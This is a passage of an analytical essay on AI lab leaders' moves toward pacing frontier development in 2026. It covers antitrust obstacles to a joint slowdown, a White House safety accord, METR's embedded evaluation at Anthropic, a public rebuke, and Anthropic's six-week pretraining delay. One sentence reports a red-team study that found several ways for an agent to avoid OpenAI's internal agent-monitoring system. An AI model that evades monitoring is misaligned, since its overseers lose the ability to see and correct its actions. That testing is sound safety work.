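A pact that escaped automatic condemnation might still be ruled illegal. In an earlier case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, which would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages at three times the loss, and suits by individual states, so they may advise against a pact that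 would eventually survive in court.

The Sherman Act, passed in 1890, did not stop Gregory Breit from writing to journal editors in 1940, because physicists did not sell their measurements in competition with one another. For the same reason, Paul Berg and his colleagues could ask every laboratory in the world to put off an experiment. AI companies compete to sell their models, which are their main product, so an agreement among them to delay new ones may run into antitrust law.

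Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before working on safety. Both positions fit Felstead's analysis, because a company can delay its own models or admit evaluators without an exemption, but may need one before it can promise a competitor that it will stop. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

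On 18 September, within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The claim looks weak on the public record, because Altman and Musk agreed with an opinion and neither promised to limit anything in return for someone else's promise. But American courts can infer an agreement from circumstances, so the claim might be stronger if the companies slowed down at the same time after such an exchange.

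In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead had also suggested guidance, and he agreed that AI companies should not have a general license to cooperate. He thought the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when a model passed certain ability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

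### An accord that did not ask anyone to slow down

On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories and says the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

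Zuckerberg endorsed the accord's audits, saying that the public needed confidence that the technology worked as intended. He could support them without changing his mind about a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord brought in people who had rejected Amodei's plan, but only by leaving out the limit on speed. The organizers of Asilomar had made a similar compromise in 1975 by keeping the agenda narrow, but they had a pause in force.

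### What the evaluators found at Anthropic

Under the September plan, evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR was already doing something close to this at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

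METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

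The finding embarrassed Anthropic, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, contrasted it with Amodei's essay. It is weak evidence that he did not mean what he wrote, because most of the year that METR measured came before September and Amodei himself had named this acceleration as his first reason for concern. It is better evidence of how much acceleration a slowdown would have to counteract.

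The episode also shows what outsiders can learn from this kind of access. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

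Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a full account of why a laboratory is improving quickly would partly show others how to do the same. But it meant that the company METR was checking decided what others could see. METR could at least say that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

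Rivals may not need to see the evidence if they trust METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and other companies for years. METR could assure each company that the others were keeping their word, so Altman and Amodei would not have to believe each other. But the arrangement would depend heavily on METR, which has so far reported on the speed of only one of the companies.

At OpenAI, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways they found for an agent to avoid it. The test was useful but much less than the ongoing access that Altman had promised.

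### New models, a public rebuke and a six-week delay

The companies kept releasing models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. These releases were consistent with the September endorsements of pacing, which allows training to continue. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders cannot tell how fast progress could otherwise be, so a release is weak evidence of whether a company has slowed down.

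The strongest public pressure on Anthropic came on 18 November, when a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called it "not a safe AI company". The signers complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

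This was an informal sanction, and it came partly from people whose good opinion had helped Anthropic recruit. Amodei treats recruitment as a source of pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practices had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in those practices. The same pressure could work against Anthropic if researchers began to refuse its offers.

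Amodei published that essay on 30 November and announced in it that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from improving models' abilities to safety projects. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he may extend the delay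 if progress by January is not good enough.

The announcement came twelve days after the statement, but this doesn't show that the critics caused the delay. Anthropic had planned to start in November, so it may already have decided to wait when the statement appeared.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). METR's estimate allows a rough check. If the delay stopped all progress at Anthropic for six weeks of a year, then at twice the old rate the company would still improve 2 × 46/52, or about 1.8, times as fast as it used to. METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives about 1.15, and its higher figure of 3 gives about 2.7. The real effect of the delay should be smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models while it waits. The delay therefore takes real time from one project, but by itself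 it would not return the company to its earlier pace.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or valued a reputation for safety. Either way, shareholders did not immediately penalize the company for a brief slowdown, which slightly weakens the excuse that the market would never allow one.

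OpenAI had made a comparable decision in August, before anyone endorsed anything, when it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity risks. AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) that by October people outside the company had used Astra to decode an old letter, so the slowdown did not keep the model from the public for long.

### Whether the leaders acted together

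| Company | Its leader's position in September | Main steps by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the three-step plan | Admitted evaluators; put off training a model by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Agreed, and promised access for evaluators | Slowed one model in August; put off selling shares to the public |
| Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | Google signed the White House accord |
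| SpaceXAI | Agreed | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Opposed a coordinated slowdown | Signed the accord |

If the leaders had acted as a core, we would expect them to have made promises conditional on one another's actions, such as OpenAI agreeing to delay a model if Anthropic delayed its own. No such exchange is public. Altman and Amodei each took steps alone and on their own timetable. The nine hours in September suggest that the leaders watched one another closely and that one prominent endorsement made the next easier. But writing a supportive post is much less risky for a leader than stopping a training run.

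Antitrust law makes the missing promises harder to interpret. Leaders who were willing to bind themselves to one another would have had good legal reasons not to say so, or not to do it. The lawsuit shows that even public agreement carried some risk. If a waiver allowed the companies to agree and they still did not, unwillingness would be the more likely explanation.

Self-interest explains much of what the laboratories said. Coxon's warning had alarmed the public, elections were less than two months away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with rules set by others. But self-interest doesn't explain as well why employees signed a statement in July, before the public became alarmed, or why Anthropic let METR publish an awkward finding just before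 its shares went on sale.

The evidence fits a request for government action better than an agreement among friends. The July signers addressed the US government. All three regulation plans relied on an outside body, and two of Amodei's three steps needed governments. In November he asked for a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The US government has already shown that it can stop a model. Parekh recalls that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

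The physicists of 1940 also turned to a national body, but they had begun withholding papers before it existed, and Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate. In 2026 the laboratory leaders asked Congress and the president for rules that neither was ready to adopt. Until such rules exist, any slowdown depends on decisions like the one Amodei has said he will reconsider in January.
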